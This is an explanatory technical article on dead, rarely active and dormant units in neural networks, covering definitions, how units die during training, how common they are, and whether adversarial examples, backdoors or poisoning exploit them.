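# Dead and rarely active units in trained neural networks, and whether adversarial inputs exploit them

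## What dead units and adversarial examples are

An artificial neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps that turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each of ten kinds of object. The steps are arranged in layers of units, also called neurons. In a trained network, some units never respond to ordinary data, and others respond only rarely. An attacker can make most image classifiers fail by changing pixels so slightly that a person would not notice. One hypothesis is that the altered pixels may work by switching on units that ordinary images leave off. However, researchers use the word "inactive" in several senses, and the hypothesis comes in three forms that need different evidence.

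### Units, pre-activations and gradients

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. The total is called the pre-activation. An activation function converts the pre-activation into the unit's output, which goes on to the next layer. Most work on dead units concerns the activation function ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive pre-activation unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

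Take a unit with two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of −0.5. For the input (1.0, 0.5) the pre-activation is 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, so the unit is on and its output is 1.0. For the input (0.2, 0.8) the pre-activation is 0.4 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.9, so the unit is off and its output is zero.

Training adjusts the weights and biases to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and training moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The ReLU is off on the input (0.2, 0.8), so a tiny change to either weight leaves its output at zero. The gradient for both weights is therefore zero, and that input has no effect on them. A unit that is off for every training input receives no correction from the loss, so it tends to stay off.

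In convolutional networks, the classic design for images, each filter is a small set of weights that slides across the whole picture and produces a grid of outputs called a channel. Researchers often count each filter as one unit, as *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) does in its study of how units die during training.

### Four meanings of "inactive"

Often "dead" means only that a unit is inactive for the current input. This is ordinary sparsity, and nothing is wrong with the unit. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, report that only 10 or 20% of activations are non-zero without any special effort to make them sparse, though the effect is weaker in convolutional networks. Because different inputs activate different units, a layer can have 90% of its units inactive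 on every image even though each unit is active on some images.

A rarely active unit is on for a small share of a data set, and the term means little unless the share and the data set are stated. A unit that responds only to one of ten equally common classes will be on for about 10% of the data, and may still be useful to the classifier. *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics* (2025), by contrast, describes a network design that reached only 47% accuracy, with 33% of the units in its output layer permanently inactive and 53.5% active on fewer than 5% of inputs. If rarely active units are counted as dead, the dead share of that layer rises from a third to more than half.

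A dead unit outputs zero on every input in a given data set, usually the training set. *Training Thinner and Deeper Neural Networks* (2022) uses this definition and also defines the opposite case, a "linear" unit, which is active on every training input, so the ReLU has no effect on those inputs. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues also require a dead unit to stay inactive as training continues.

The definition of a dead unit has to specify the data set. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, point out that any unit whose weights are not all zero has a whole half-space of possible inputs that would switch it on. Whether the unit is always off therefore depends on whether those inputs can occur. If the unit in the example above had a bias of −2.5, its pre-activation could not exceed 2.0 − 2.5 = −0.5 for inputs between 0 and 1, yet the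 input (2, 0) would switch it on. In the first layer, pixel values never reach 2, so the unit would always be off. Deeper in the network, a unit's inputs are the outputs of other units, and it is computationally hard to find out which combinations can occur. A single input that activates a unit is enough to disprove that it is always off, but a proof has to cover every valid input. A training set is a tiny sample of the valid images, so a unit that is dead on 50,000 photographs may respond to some other picture, possibly one that an attacker has designed.

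Researchers often check for dead units on less data than the full training set. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found that 512 training examples were enough for removing dead units (2,048 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs). *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) tested whether units output zero throughout one batch of 8,192 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. About 30% of units did so at step 50,000 of a million-step run. Holding those units at zero from then on did no apparent harm, but holding the same share of randomly chosen units at zero made performance collapse.

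Small samples are good enough for deciding which units to delete, but they are weak evidence that a unit never activates. A unit that activates on one image in 10,000 has a 95% chance of being inactive on all 512 images in a random sample. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the same problem in networks trained to break a language model's activity into separate features, where counting within a single batch often marks rare features as dead. The remedy was to count over a window of 10,000 training steps, or 10 to 50 million tokens.

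The last meaning is stably inactive, which describes a unit that has been proved to stay off for every allowed perturbation of a given input. (Serra and colleagues use the same term for a stronger property, being off for every valid input to the network.) At the input (0.2, 0.8), the original example unit has a pre-activation of −0.9. If an attacker may change each coordinate by at most 0.1, the pre-activation can rise by at most 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, to −0.6, so the unit is stably inactive. If the limit is 0.4, the attacker can reach (0.6, 0.4), where the pre-activation is 0.3 and the unit is on.

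*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) describes how verification software for real networks calculates a lower and an upper bound on each pre-activation across all the allowed perturbations. If the upper bound is at or below zero, the unit is provably stably inactive. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports that many ReLUs are provably always on or always off around a given image, but that this number falls as the allowed perturbation grows. The bounds can be loose, so the lack of a proof that a unit stays inactive is not evidence that an attack can switch it on. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) found that a simple bounding method overstated the number of unstable units in the third layer of their digit classifiers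 by as much as 128.5%, and an improved method by up to 36.8%.

A unit can be stably inactive without being dead, and vice versa. The example unit is stably inactive around (0.2, 0.8) but fully on at (1.0, 0.5), so it is not dead. A dead unit may have a pre-activation just below zero on many images, where a small change to the image would activate it.

### Dormant units in networks without exact zeros

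Many current networks do not use ReLU. According to *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026), GELU became standard in early language models such as BERT and GPT-2, and SwiGLU is now widely used. GELU multiplies the pre-activation by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. A pre-activation of −1 gives about −0.16 and one of −3 gives about −0.004, which are small but not zero. SwiGLU multiplies two weighted sums together after passing one of them through Swish, a similar smooth curve. If a unit counts as off only when its output is exactly zero, almost no unit in such a network is ever off.

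A unit with a negative activation is not necessarily off. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes a language-model unit that responds to the word "again" and whose behaviour in some contexts depends on a negative Swish value.

Researchers therefore turn to a looser notion, the dormant unit, which is close to zero, or makes little difference to the output, on ordinary inputs. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the most explicit version. They take the average absolute activation of a unit over a stated distribution of inputs and divide it by the average for its layer:

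score of unit i = (mean of |hᵢ(x)| over inputs x) ÷ (mean of the same quantity over all units in the layer)

A unit is τ-dormant if its score is at most τ. With ReLU and τ = 0, this means the unit is dead on those inputs. Sokar and colleagues used τ = 0.1 in most of their experiments on repairing networks. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues instead require the activation to stay below a fixed threshold, such as 0.01, on every input. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) averages the absolute activation of SwiGLU units over the tokens of each prompt. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) sets a separate criterion for each activation function because their output ranges differ so much.

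Average activations can mislead when studying attacks. Suppose the typical unit in a layer has a mean activation of 1, and another unit outputs zero except on one input in 1,000, where it reaches 20. Its score is about 0.02, so it counts as dormant at τ = 0.1, yet when it fires it is among the strongest signals in the layer. A unit with a small output can also still respond to changes in its input. GELU outputs exactly zero at a pre-activation of zero, but its slope there is one half, so a slight change to the input still changes the output. Largely for this reason, *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reserves the word "silent" for units whose activation and gradient are both zero.

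### Adversarial examples, budgets and attacks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a given image, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel in its valid range. They found a misclassified near-copy of every image they tried, on every network they studied. Some of those networks were linear classifiers with no hidden units, so activating silent units cannot explain every adversarial example, though it might still explain how attacks work in deep networks that have such units.

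In most later work, an adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a budget fixed in advance, so that a network trained in the ordinary way gets it wrong. This perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε), usually limits the change to each pixel (the maximum norm, or ℓ∞). *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) motivates this limit by the precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, so there is no good reason for a classifier to react to smaller changes.

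The budgets in common use are larger. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for MNIST (handwritten digits), and by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The main alternative limits the Euclidean length (ℓ2) of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Figures in the two norms are not comparable. For example, changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.3 gives a Euclidean length of 8.4.

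Attacks follow a gradient too, but they hold the weights fixed and change the pixels. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of this kind and after each one pulls the image back inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, starting from a random point within the budget. As in training, no gradient passes through a ReLU unit while it is off. The gradient at the pixels therefore carries no information about how to switch the unit on. The unit turns on only if the random start, or steps that raise the loss through other paths, happen to lift its pre-activation above zero. The gradient then includes the unit, and later steps can raise the loss through it.

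Adversarial training means training on adversarial examples made afresh as the weights change. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over the weights: the average, over the data, of the largest loss any allowed perturbation can cause

PGD approximately finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most, and training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed input. The paper's MNIST network with ordinary training fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under the one-step attack. The adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack tested. CIFAR-10 was much harder, and the adversarially trained network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

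### Backdoors

An adversarial example exploits a weakness that ordinary training produced by accident, and leaves the network unchanged. A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger, planted by someone who controls the training data or the weights. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the example of a small square of white pixels that makes a poisoned model output the attacker's chosen label. NIST classes adversarial examples as attacks on a trained model, and says backdoor poisoning requires control over both the training data and the test inputs.

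A backdoor trigger has to be rare in normal use, or users would notice it. A unit that is silent on clean data and fires on the trigger works well for this, and the attacker can create one. Finding such a unit in a backdoored network shows what an attacker can build into it, but it is weak evidence about what PGD finds in a network that nobody has tampered with.

### Three forms of the hypothesis

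All three forms assume that training constrains a network's behaviour only on the activations its training data produce. They differ on which activations an attack exploits.

Under the dead-unit form of the hypothesis, attacks succeed by activating units that almost no clean input of any class activates. If so, units that stay inactive over a large clean sample should activate under attack, far more than under random noise of the same size. Deleting these units should barely change clean accuracy and make the network much harder to fool, even for an attacker who reruns PGD on the altered network.

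In the class-rare form, attacks activate units that are rarely active on clean inputs of the true class, though other classes may use them. If so, a picture of a cat that the network misclassifies as a dog should activate units that pictures of real dogs activate, and deleting those units should reduce accuracy on dogs. This form is the easiest to confirm and the least informative, because a network that outputs "dog" will usually have dog-like activity in its last layers whatever caused the error. The observation is stronger evidence in early layers, or when an experiment shows that the activity causes the error.

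An activation pattern records which units in a layer are on and which are off for one input. The unfamiliar-pattern form holds that attacks produce patterns not seen on clean data, though each unit may behave normally on its own. Counts of single units should then look normal under attack, while a test that considers units jointly should tell adversarial images from clean ones. The comparison has to use clean images held back from training, because a layer of 100 ReLUs has about 10³⁰ possible patterns, and most new photographs may well produce one that no training image did. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that clean images and their adversarial versions lie in different linear regions, which in a ReLU network means that their activation patterns differ. It also found that the network's behaviour is markedly less linear along the attack direction than along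 a random one. The difference in patterns leaves open whether other clean images ever produce the same patterns as the adversarial ones.

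## How units die during training

A ReLU unit dies when an update leaves its pre-activation negative on every training example, and a single bad step can keep it dead for the rest of training. Researchers have traced these deaths to unlucky starting weights, large or noisy updates, regularisation and wrong labels, but they disagree about how much of the process is accidental.

### The zero-gradient trap

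For one training example, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes

z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

h = max(0, z)

The next layer multiplies the output h by an outgoing weight v and adds the result to the pre-activation of one of its own units. Let g be the rate at which the loss changes with h, and let δ be the rate at which it changes with that later pre-activation. Let s be the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 if z is positive and 0 if z is negative. The gradients are then

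for each incoming weight: ∂L/∂wⱼ = g · s · xⱼ

for the bias: ∂L/∂b = g · s

for the outgoing weight: ∂L/∂v = δ · h

If z is negative, s is zero and the first two gradients vanish. The output h is also zero, so the third vanishes too. If z is negative on every example, all three gradients are zero in every batch. The outgoing weight then keeps the value it had when the unit died, unless training uses weight decay, which shrinks weights regardless of the loss. *How Does Fourier Analysis Network Work?* (2025) points out that s also multiplies the gradient passed back through the unit, so a dead unit contributes nothing to the training of earlier layers. Those layers still learn through the units that remain alive.

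A single update can be enough. Take the example unit from the previous section, with weights of 2 and −1, a bias of −0.5 and inputs between 0 and 1. Its highest possible pre-activation is 1.5, at the input (1, 0). Suppose the next training example is (1.0, 0.5), where the output is 1.0, and that g is 2, meaning that a lower output would reduce the loss. The learning rate sets the size of each step. At a learning rate of 0.5, training subtracts 0.5 × 2 = 1 times the input from the weights, and 1 from the bias:

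w₁ = 2 − 1 × 1.0 = 1.0

w₂ = −1 − 1 × 0.5 = −1.5

b = −0.5 − 1 = −1.5

The highest possible pre-activation is now 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, so no valid input can activate the unit. The step was in the right direction but too large. At a learning rate of 0.05, the same example would have lowered the output from 1.0 to 0.775, and the unit would have kept learning. Here, any learning rate of 0.375 or more kills the unit.

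### Death at initialisation

Some units are dead before the first update. Training starts from random weights, usually drawn symmetrically around zero, so a unit is as likely to be off as on for any given input. All N units of a layer are off together with probability (1/2)^N, and then nothing about the input reaches the later layers. Lu, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Dying ReLU and Initialization*, prove that the chance of an L-layer network starting out entirely dead, with the same output for every input, is at most

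1 − (1 − (1/2)^N)^(L−1)

For ten layers, this gives 92% at width 2, 25% at width 5 and just under 1% at width 10. They also prove that at any fixed width the chance approaches 100% as the network gets deeper. Two ReLU units can represent the function |x| exactly, but in their demonstration a ten-layer network of width 2 trained to fit it collapsed to a constant in more than 90% of 1,000 runs.

Rister and Rubin (2020), in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*, bound the probability from both sides. For k layers of n units each,

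(1 − 2^(−n))^k ≤ P(alive) ≤ (1 − 2^(−n²−n))^(k−1)

The lower bound is the chance that one particular input activates at least one unit in every layer, since one such input is enough to keep the network alive. The upper bound comes from the case where none of a layer's n² + n weights and biases is positive. That layer's inputs are ReLU outputs, which cannot be negative, so all its units are off. By the lower bound, a deeper network is still likely to start alive if it is also slightly wider. For example, a 100-layer network with 14 units per layer has a better than 99% chance of starting alive.

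Most image classifiers have far more than 14 channels per layer, and Lu, Karniadakis and Su accept in *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (2018) that practical networks are wide enough to avoid the problem. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's pre-activations across a batch of examples, also helps. In the same paper, it prevented networks from collapsing, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.

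Some units can be dead at initialization even when the network as a whole is not. In *Trainability of ReLU networks and Data-dependent Initialization*, Shin and Karniadakis (2019) calculate that each unit has a one-in-four chance of starting dead in a network with one hidden layer, random biases and a single input between −1 and 1. A two-unit network will therefore fail more than 43% of the time on a task that needs both units. Starting the biases at zero removes the risk in this setting, although Shin and Karniadakis warn that it often leads to poor solutions for other reasons.

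### Large steps, noise and regularisation

In most practical networks the units start alive, so any dead ones must have died during training. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) calculates the step size needed to kill a unit in a very small model, where a ReLU unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight that start equal. Up to a step size of √27/2 − 1, about 1.6, the unit can never die. Above that value, an update can push the incoming weight below zero, and the unit then stays dead. The model has no noise, and training converges to the correct solution only for step sizes below 1, so the unit dies only at step sizes that already prevent convergence to that solution.

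Training uses one learning rate for units with very different gradients, and estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) proposed that a rate suitable for most units may be too high for a few. Its experiments imitated this by multiplying the rate for chosen units at intervals and leaving the rest at 0.01. Momentum makes units more likely to die, because it moves the weights along a running average of past gradients and can carry a unit past the point where its own gradient vanishes. In *The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU* (2020), Arnekvist, Carvalho and colleagues analyse how this happens to a single unit. They also find that units in networks trained to predict numbers die more easily when the targets hardly vary.

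Dufort-Labbé and colleagues tracked inactive filters in a ResNet-18 image classifier as it trained on CIFAR-10. The network had 3,904 filters in its convolutional layers. The number of inactive filters jumped early in training, then fluctuated slightly and levelled off. A significant share of the filters died, especially at high learning rates.

They explain the build-up by an asymmetry. Noisy gradients push the weights of a live unit about at random, and some of these pushes take it into the inactive region. There the gradient is zero, and so is the noise, so nothing pushes the unit back out. In the simplest version of their model, a single weight starts at w₀ > 0, takes a random walk and stops for good when it reaches zero. With learning rate η, the chance that it is still alive after time t is

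P(alive at t) = erf(w₀ / √(2ηt))

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. With w₀ = 1, the chance of survival is 68% when ηt = 1 and 8% when ηt = 100. Units that start closer to zero die sooner, as do units trained at a higher rate.

To test the role of noise, the researchers trained small networks on 10,000 MNIST images. In one condition they subtracted the true gradient from each update, leaving only the batch noise, so the network could learn nothing useful. About as many units died as in normal training. Deaths also accumulated quickly when they added Gaussian noise to the weights of live units only. Far fewer units died when they added the same noise to every unit, because it could move dead units back into the active region. These last two conditions differ only in whether dead units receive noise, so the result is good evidence that the asymmetry matters. However,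 the random-walk model wrongly predicts that every unit eventually dies. In real training, deaths level off once the network fits its training data and the gradients fade.

Other settings had the effects this account predicts. Smaller batches, which make the gradient noisier, raised the share of dead units in the ResNet-18. So did a stronger penalty on large weights (regularisation), which keeps pre-activations near zero, where a small change can turn a unit off. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues removed 62% of the units in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet by combining scheduled regularisation with extra noise on live units, and accuracy fell from 75.0% to 71.5%. Training aimed at provable robustness also leaves many units inactive.

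The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also had a large effect on how many units died. More units died under Adam than under gradient descent with momentum. Adam divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's recent size. The researchers suggest that when a unit's gradients are tiny, this divisor becomes so small that a few noisier batches can produce an enormous step, but they did not test this directly.

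### Noisy labels

Wrong labels can kill units even when the steps are small. In *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks*, Cornacchia, Hazła and colleagues (2021) studied training in which every example gets a fresh random label each time it appears. A network does best on such labels by outputting something close to zero, so training reduces the contribution of each active unit, which it can do by lowering the unit's bias. In their experiments with one hidden layer, the biases fell steadily until almost no input activated any unit.

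Without biases, whether units died depended on the data. When inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, a unit that is off for x must be on for −x, so it cannot be off for every input. The weights shrank towards zero instead. Pixel values are never negative, so a unit can be off for every image. For a simplified kind of non-negative data, the paper proves that a large learning rate kills every hidden unit, while a small one leaves at least about half of them active on each input. On MNIST with random labels, a learning rate as low as 0.001 killed them all.

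Few real data sets are that noisy, and less noise had a smaller effect. With random labels in 10% of training steps, the share of hidden units active on a typical MNIST image fell from 25% to 6%, and test accuracy improved. These shares are per image, so they do not measure how many units were dead.

### Slow learning in rarely active units

A unit that is on for a few examples is not trapped, but it gets few corrections. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, analyse how quickly such a unit learns. Their model is a single ReLU unit with normally distributed inputs, trained to match a linear target. Close to the solution, almost every component of the average error shrinks after k steps by the factor

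(1 − η · p)^k

where η is the learning rate and p is the probability that the unit is active. At a rate of 0.01, a unit that is active half the time halves its error in about 140 steps. One that is active on 0.5% of examples takes about 14,000. Raising the learning rate does not solve the problem, because a few other components of the error would then become unstable. Simulations with p between 0.8 and 0.05 agreed closely with the formula.

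Douglas and Yu conclude that "dying" units are mainly a problem of slow learning, regardless of how the weights are initialized. Their model does not cover units that no example activates, because it assumes that a unit is already near its solution and that some examples still activate it. It shows that training has less control over a unit as the unit's activity falls, with no sharp boundary between rarely active units and dead ones. They also measured VGG and ResNet classifiers on CIFAR-10. In layers without skip connections, which carry a layer's input forward around it, the average unit ended up active less than half the time, and activity generally fell with depth. The least active layers also tended to be the slowest to settle.

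### Whether dead units revive

The argument that a dead unit stays dead assumes that its inputs are fixed. This is true in the first layer, where inputs come straight from the data, and Shin and Karniadakis show that the loss gradient can never revive a dead unit there. A deeper unit's inputs are the outputs of earlier layers, which keep changing as long as other units carry the gradient back to them. The paper therefore distinguishes tentative death from permanent death. For example, a deeper unit with weights of 1 and −1 and a bias of −0.5 is dead while its first input stays below 0.5, but a larger first input could revive it. A deeper unit whose weights and bias are all negative is permanently dead, because ReLU outputs cannot be negative. If a whole layer dies, no gradient reaches the layers before it, so none of the dead layer's units can recover.

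How often units revive depends on how they are trained. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) holds that ReLU units are often dead for a while but rarely for all of training. In the ResNet-18 experiments, by contrast, over 99% of the filters that went inactive under Adam were dead at the end, compared with about 75% under gradient descent with momentum. Revivals there came mostly when the learning rate dropped, and most of the revived filters soon died again. Adding a term to the loss that acts directly on the weights can also revive units. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) uses a penalty that keeps the weight vectors in a layer close to perpendicular. When the weights of live units change, the penalty also rotates the weights of dead units, which can revive some of them but is not guaranteed to.

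Language models provide the main evidence against treating deaths as accidents. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* tracked a six-layer model whose learning rate rose to its peak over the first 5,000 steps and then declined. Few units switched off in the first 8,000 steps, and many did so afterwards. If stray batches were the cause, deaths should have been common around the peak. In the last layer, 12.2% of units were off in the first batch and came into use later, while only 3.8% switched off. In the first layer, by contrast, almost none came into use, and most of the units active at the start switched off. The paper attributes the revivals to changes in earlier layers and suggests that the model is settling on a particular set of features rather than losing units at random.

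The timing of the deaths is weaker evidence than it looks. If the learning rate declines over the full million steps, it is still above 99% of its peak at step 50,000, so the later deaths also happened at a high learning rate. A random walk also takes time to reach the boundary, so a delay fits the account of Dufort-Labbé and colleagues, though it counts against sudden death from one extreme batch. The learning rate also affected the language model. With a peak learning rate one third of the usual value, 77% of all units were in use at the end of training instead of 70%, and 37% instead of 13% in the first layer. Raising the peak above its usual value did not reduce the overall share further.

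The differences between layers are harder to attribute to chance, and they don't seem to come from a surplus of units either. When the researchers trained a second model with only as many units in each layer as the first model had ended up using, a similar share of each layer switched off again, even though the smaller model performed substantially worse.

Late deaths also occur in image classifiers. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) trained networks long after they had fitted their data, and in one layer the share of dead units rose from 14% to 24% on CIFAR-10 and from 20% to 56% on CIFAR-100. Most of these units had specialised, staying silent for some classes and active for others, so they are more relevant to the class-rare form of the hypothesis than to the dead-unit form.

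### Killing units on purpose

If particular updates kill units, someone who controls the training data might be able to cause those updates deliberately. In *Let the Neurons Die* (September 2026), Li, Qiu and colleagues tried this on a fully connected MNIST classifier. They aimed to spoil training, not to fool a trained network.

Their mildest attack only reorders the data. At each position, it tries the unused examples in a pool of 5,000 and picks the one that leaves the sum of the weights in a chosen layer lowest, to try to push pre-activations below zero. With 100 of the 60,000 training images arranged this way at the start, accuracy after five epochs (passes through the data) was 95.04%, against 95.93% in normal training. Arranging 20 images gave 95.39% and arranging 50 gave 95.67%, so the effect did not grow steadily with the number of images.

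The stronger attacks add synthetic images. The attacker first damages a private copy of the network, either by reordering its training data or by rearranging its weights. The attacker then designs images whose gradients resemble those that real images of one digit produce in the damaged copy. Adding 200 such images, all labelled as the same digit, to the shuffled training set of a fresh network left accuracy at about 86–88% in most cases. This happened for nine of the ten digits when the copy was damaged by reordering, and for eight when its weights were rearranged. Some networks recovered within the five epochs, as did those given 2,000 synthetic images covering all ten digits.

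Li and colleagues ran each condition with only one random seed, so differences of less than a percentage point between orderings may be chance. The losses from poisoning are too large and consistent to be chance, but five epochs are too few to show that they would last. The study mainly measured accuracy, not the number of dead units, so the cause of the losses is unclear. A network that had stopped recognising one digit would also lose about ten points, with or without dead units, because each digit makes up about a tenth of the test set.

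## How common dead and rarely active units are

The published share of dead units in a layer ranges from zero to more than 80%. Much of that spread comes from differences in which inputs researchers tried and how many, how small an output they treated as zero, and which layer they examined.

### What a silent sample can prove

Suppose a unit activates on a share p of all inputs. The chance that it stays silent on N independent inputs is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the silence at 95% confidence:

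p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

A unit that is silent on 10,000 inputs may still activate on up to 0.03% of all inputs. This is the 95% confidence limit, which is about 3/n for n inputs (the 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded). The limit is about 0.6% for the 512 training examples that Dufort-Labbé and colleagues used to find dead units, and 0.006% for 50,000 photographs.

This limit applies to one unit chosen in advance. If a layer had 1,000 units that all activated at a rate of 3/N, about 50 of them would look dead. A 95% confidence limit that covers all 1,000 units at once is about 10/N, or 0.1% for 10,000 inputs.

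Rarely active units can pass for dead in a small sample. Adding inputs can only lower the number of units that look dead.

Tokens in text are not independent, because neighbouring tokens usually share a subject. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* used a batch of 8,192 tokens, made up of 16 sequences of 512 tokens. If the tokens were independent, a unit inactive on all of them could activate on at most 0.04% of tokens. But a unit that responds only to chemistry, for example, will activate on many tokens in a few documents, so the sample is closer to 16 independent draws than to 8,192. A unit that activates somewhere in 17% of sequences still has a 5% chance of being inactive in all 16.

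The limit also holds only for inputs from the same source as the sample, so it does not cover adversarial images. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) treats a high share of dead units, somewhere above 10–40%, as a possible sign of training problems or an unrepresentative sample.

### Counts from model extraction

Researchers who try to copy a ReLU network by querying it have a practical reason to look for units that never switch. Along a line through the input space, the network's output has a constant slope until some unit turns on or off. The researchers search for points where the slope changes, and from several such points for the same unit, they can work out its weights up to a scaling factor. A unit that never switches gives them no such points. The copy can omit a unit that is always off, since it contributes nothing to the output, but omitting one that is always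 on will make the copy wrong because that unit still feeds later layers.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, define both cases by probability, for inputs drawn from a stated distribution:

a unit is ε-dead if P(active) ≤ ε

a unit is ε-persistent if P(inactive) ≤ ε

Here ε is a rate of activation, not the perturbation budget. Unless ε is zero, the definition covers rarely active units as well as dead ones. According to the paper, an attacker with N queries is unlikely to see a unit switch if ε is below 1/N. The 3/N limit follows from the same reasoning at a higher level of confidence.

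Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer classifiers with 256 units per hidden layer on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They fed the networks Gaussian noise and recorded how often each layer's least active unit was on and how often its most active unit was off. Both frequencies shrank exponentially with depth. They attribute this to the outputs of earlier ReLUs covering only part of the space of possible values, so the boundary where a deeper unit switches on or off may lie where few or no inputs arrive.

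These figures describe the most extreme of 256 units, so they don't give the share of units that are dead. They were also measured on noise inputs, and a unit that is inactive on noise may well respond to a handwritten digit.

The counts in the paper are small. In a digit classifier with nine hidden layers of 128 units, the attack treated four units in the fourth layer as unrecoverable, and the analysis identified two as dead and two as persistent. A version with 64 units per layer had one persistent unit in that layer. According to Ito and colleagues, one earlier extraction study reported no persistent units in its network, and another described them as rare.

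*Navigating the Deep* (2025) defines "always on" and "always off" relative to the region of inputs the attacker can query. It calls the network without either kind of unit the "effective architecture". In its example network, which has eight hidden layers of eight units each, one unit in the fourth layer was always off. That is 12.5% of the layer, but eight units are too few to give a precise share.

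### Differences between layers

Larger counts come from the feed-forward layers of language models, which process each token separately and hold most of the model's weights. The six-layer model in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* had 32,768 units in each of these layers, and roughly 30% of all these units ended up silent. The share was 86.7% in the first layer, from 14% to 29% in the middle four, and 4.4% in the last. Only 3% of the first layer's units were silent at the start of training.

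The same paper mentions an earlier study of language models, by Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), which found many units that never activated over a broad set of data, mostly in early layers. In Ito and colleagues' classifiers, the extremes grew with depth. These results may not conflict, because they measure different things. A layer can contain one unit that almost never activates and still have very few dead units overall. Transformers also have skip connections, which the classifiers lacked.

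Narrower versions of the six-layer model used a larger share of their units, both on each token and over a batch. Versions with 10 and 14 layers tended to use a larger share of their units over a batch than a six-layer version of the same width, although one middle layer of the 14-layer model used very few of its units.

### Sparse language models

Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, deliberately made models sparse to save computation. Their units multiply two weighted sums, as in SwiGLU, but pass the first one (the gate) through a ReLU, so the output is exactly zero whenever that sum is zero or negative. They added a penalty during training proportional to the average absolute activation. Most experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 5,632 units in each feed-forward layer, trained on 30 billion tokens of web text.

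The paper counts a unit as dead if it is inactive throughout a training step of 1,048,576 tokens. With the recommended penalty, over 30% of units were dead on average across layers, and stronger penalties raised the share. Most of these units had become inactive within the first 1,000 of 30,000 steps. The paper describes them as permanently inactive, but its criterion covers only a single step. Each step contains 512 sequences, so if we cautiously treat only whole sequences as independent, a unit that meets the criterion could still be active in up to 0.6% of sequences.

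The dead units did no evident harm. The sparse model averaged 46.2% on seven tests of reasoning and common sense, compared with 46.4% for the same model without the penalty. Its next-token prediction loss was about 2% higher (2.297 compared with 2.255).

In a further experiment, Cetin and colleagues slightly shrank the gate weights of dead units after every training step and mixed in fresh random noise. Almost no units then stayed dead. Accuracy was 46.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. The loss was 2.298, practically the same as before, so the extra loss seems to come from the penalty and not from the dead units. In a model like this, having 30% of units dead is not good evidence of failed training, even though that share falls within the warning range in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*.

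### Why sparse activity does not imply many dead units

The models with and without revived units both activated an average of 29 units per layer on each token, or 0.5% of the total. But over 30% of units were dead in the model without revived units, compared with almost none in the other.

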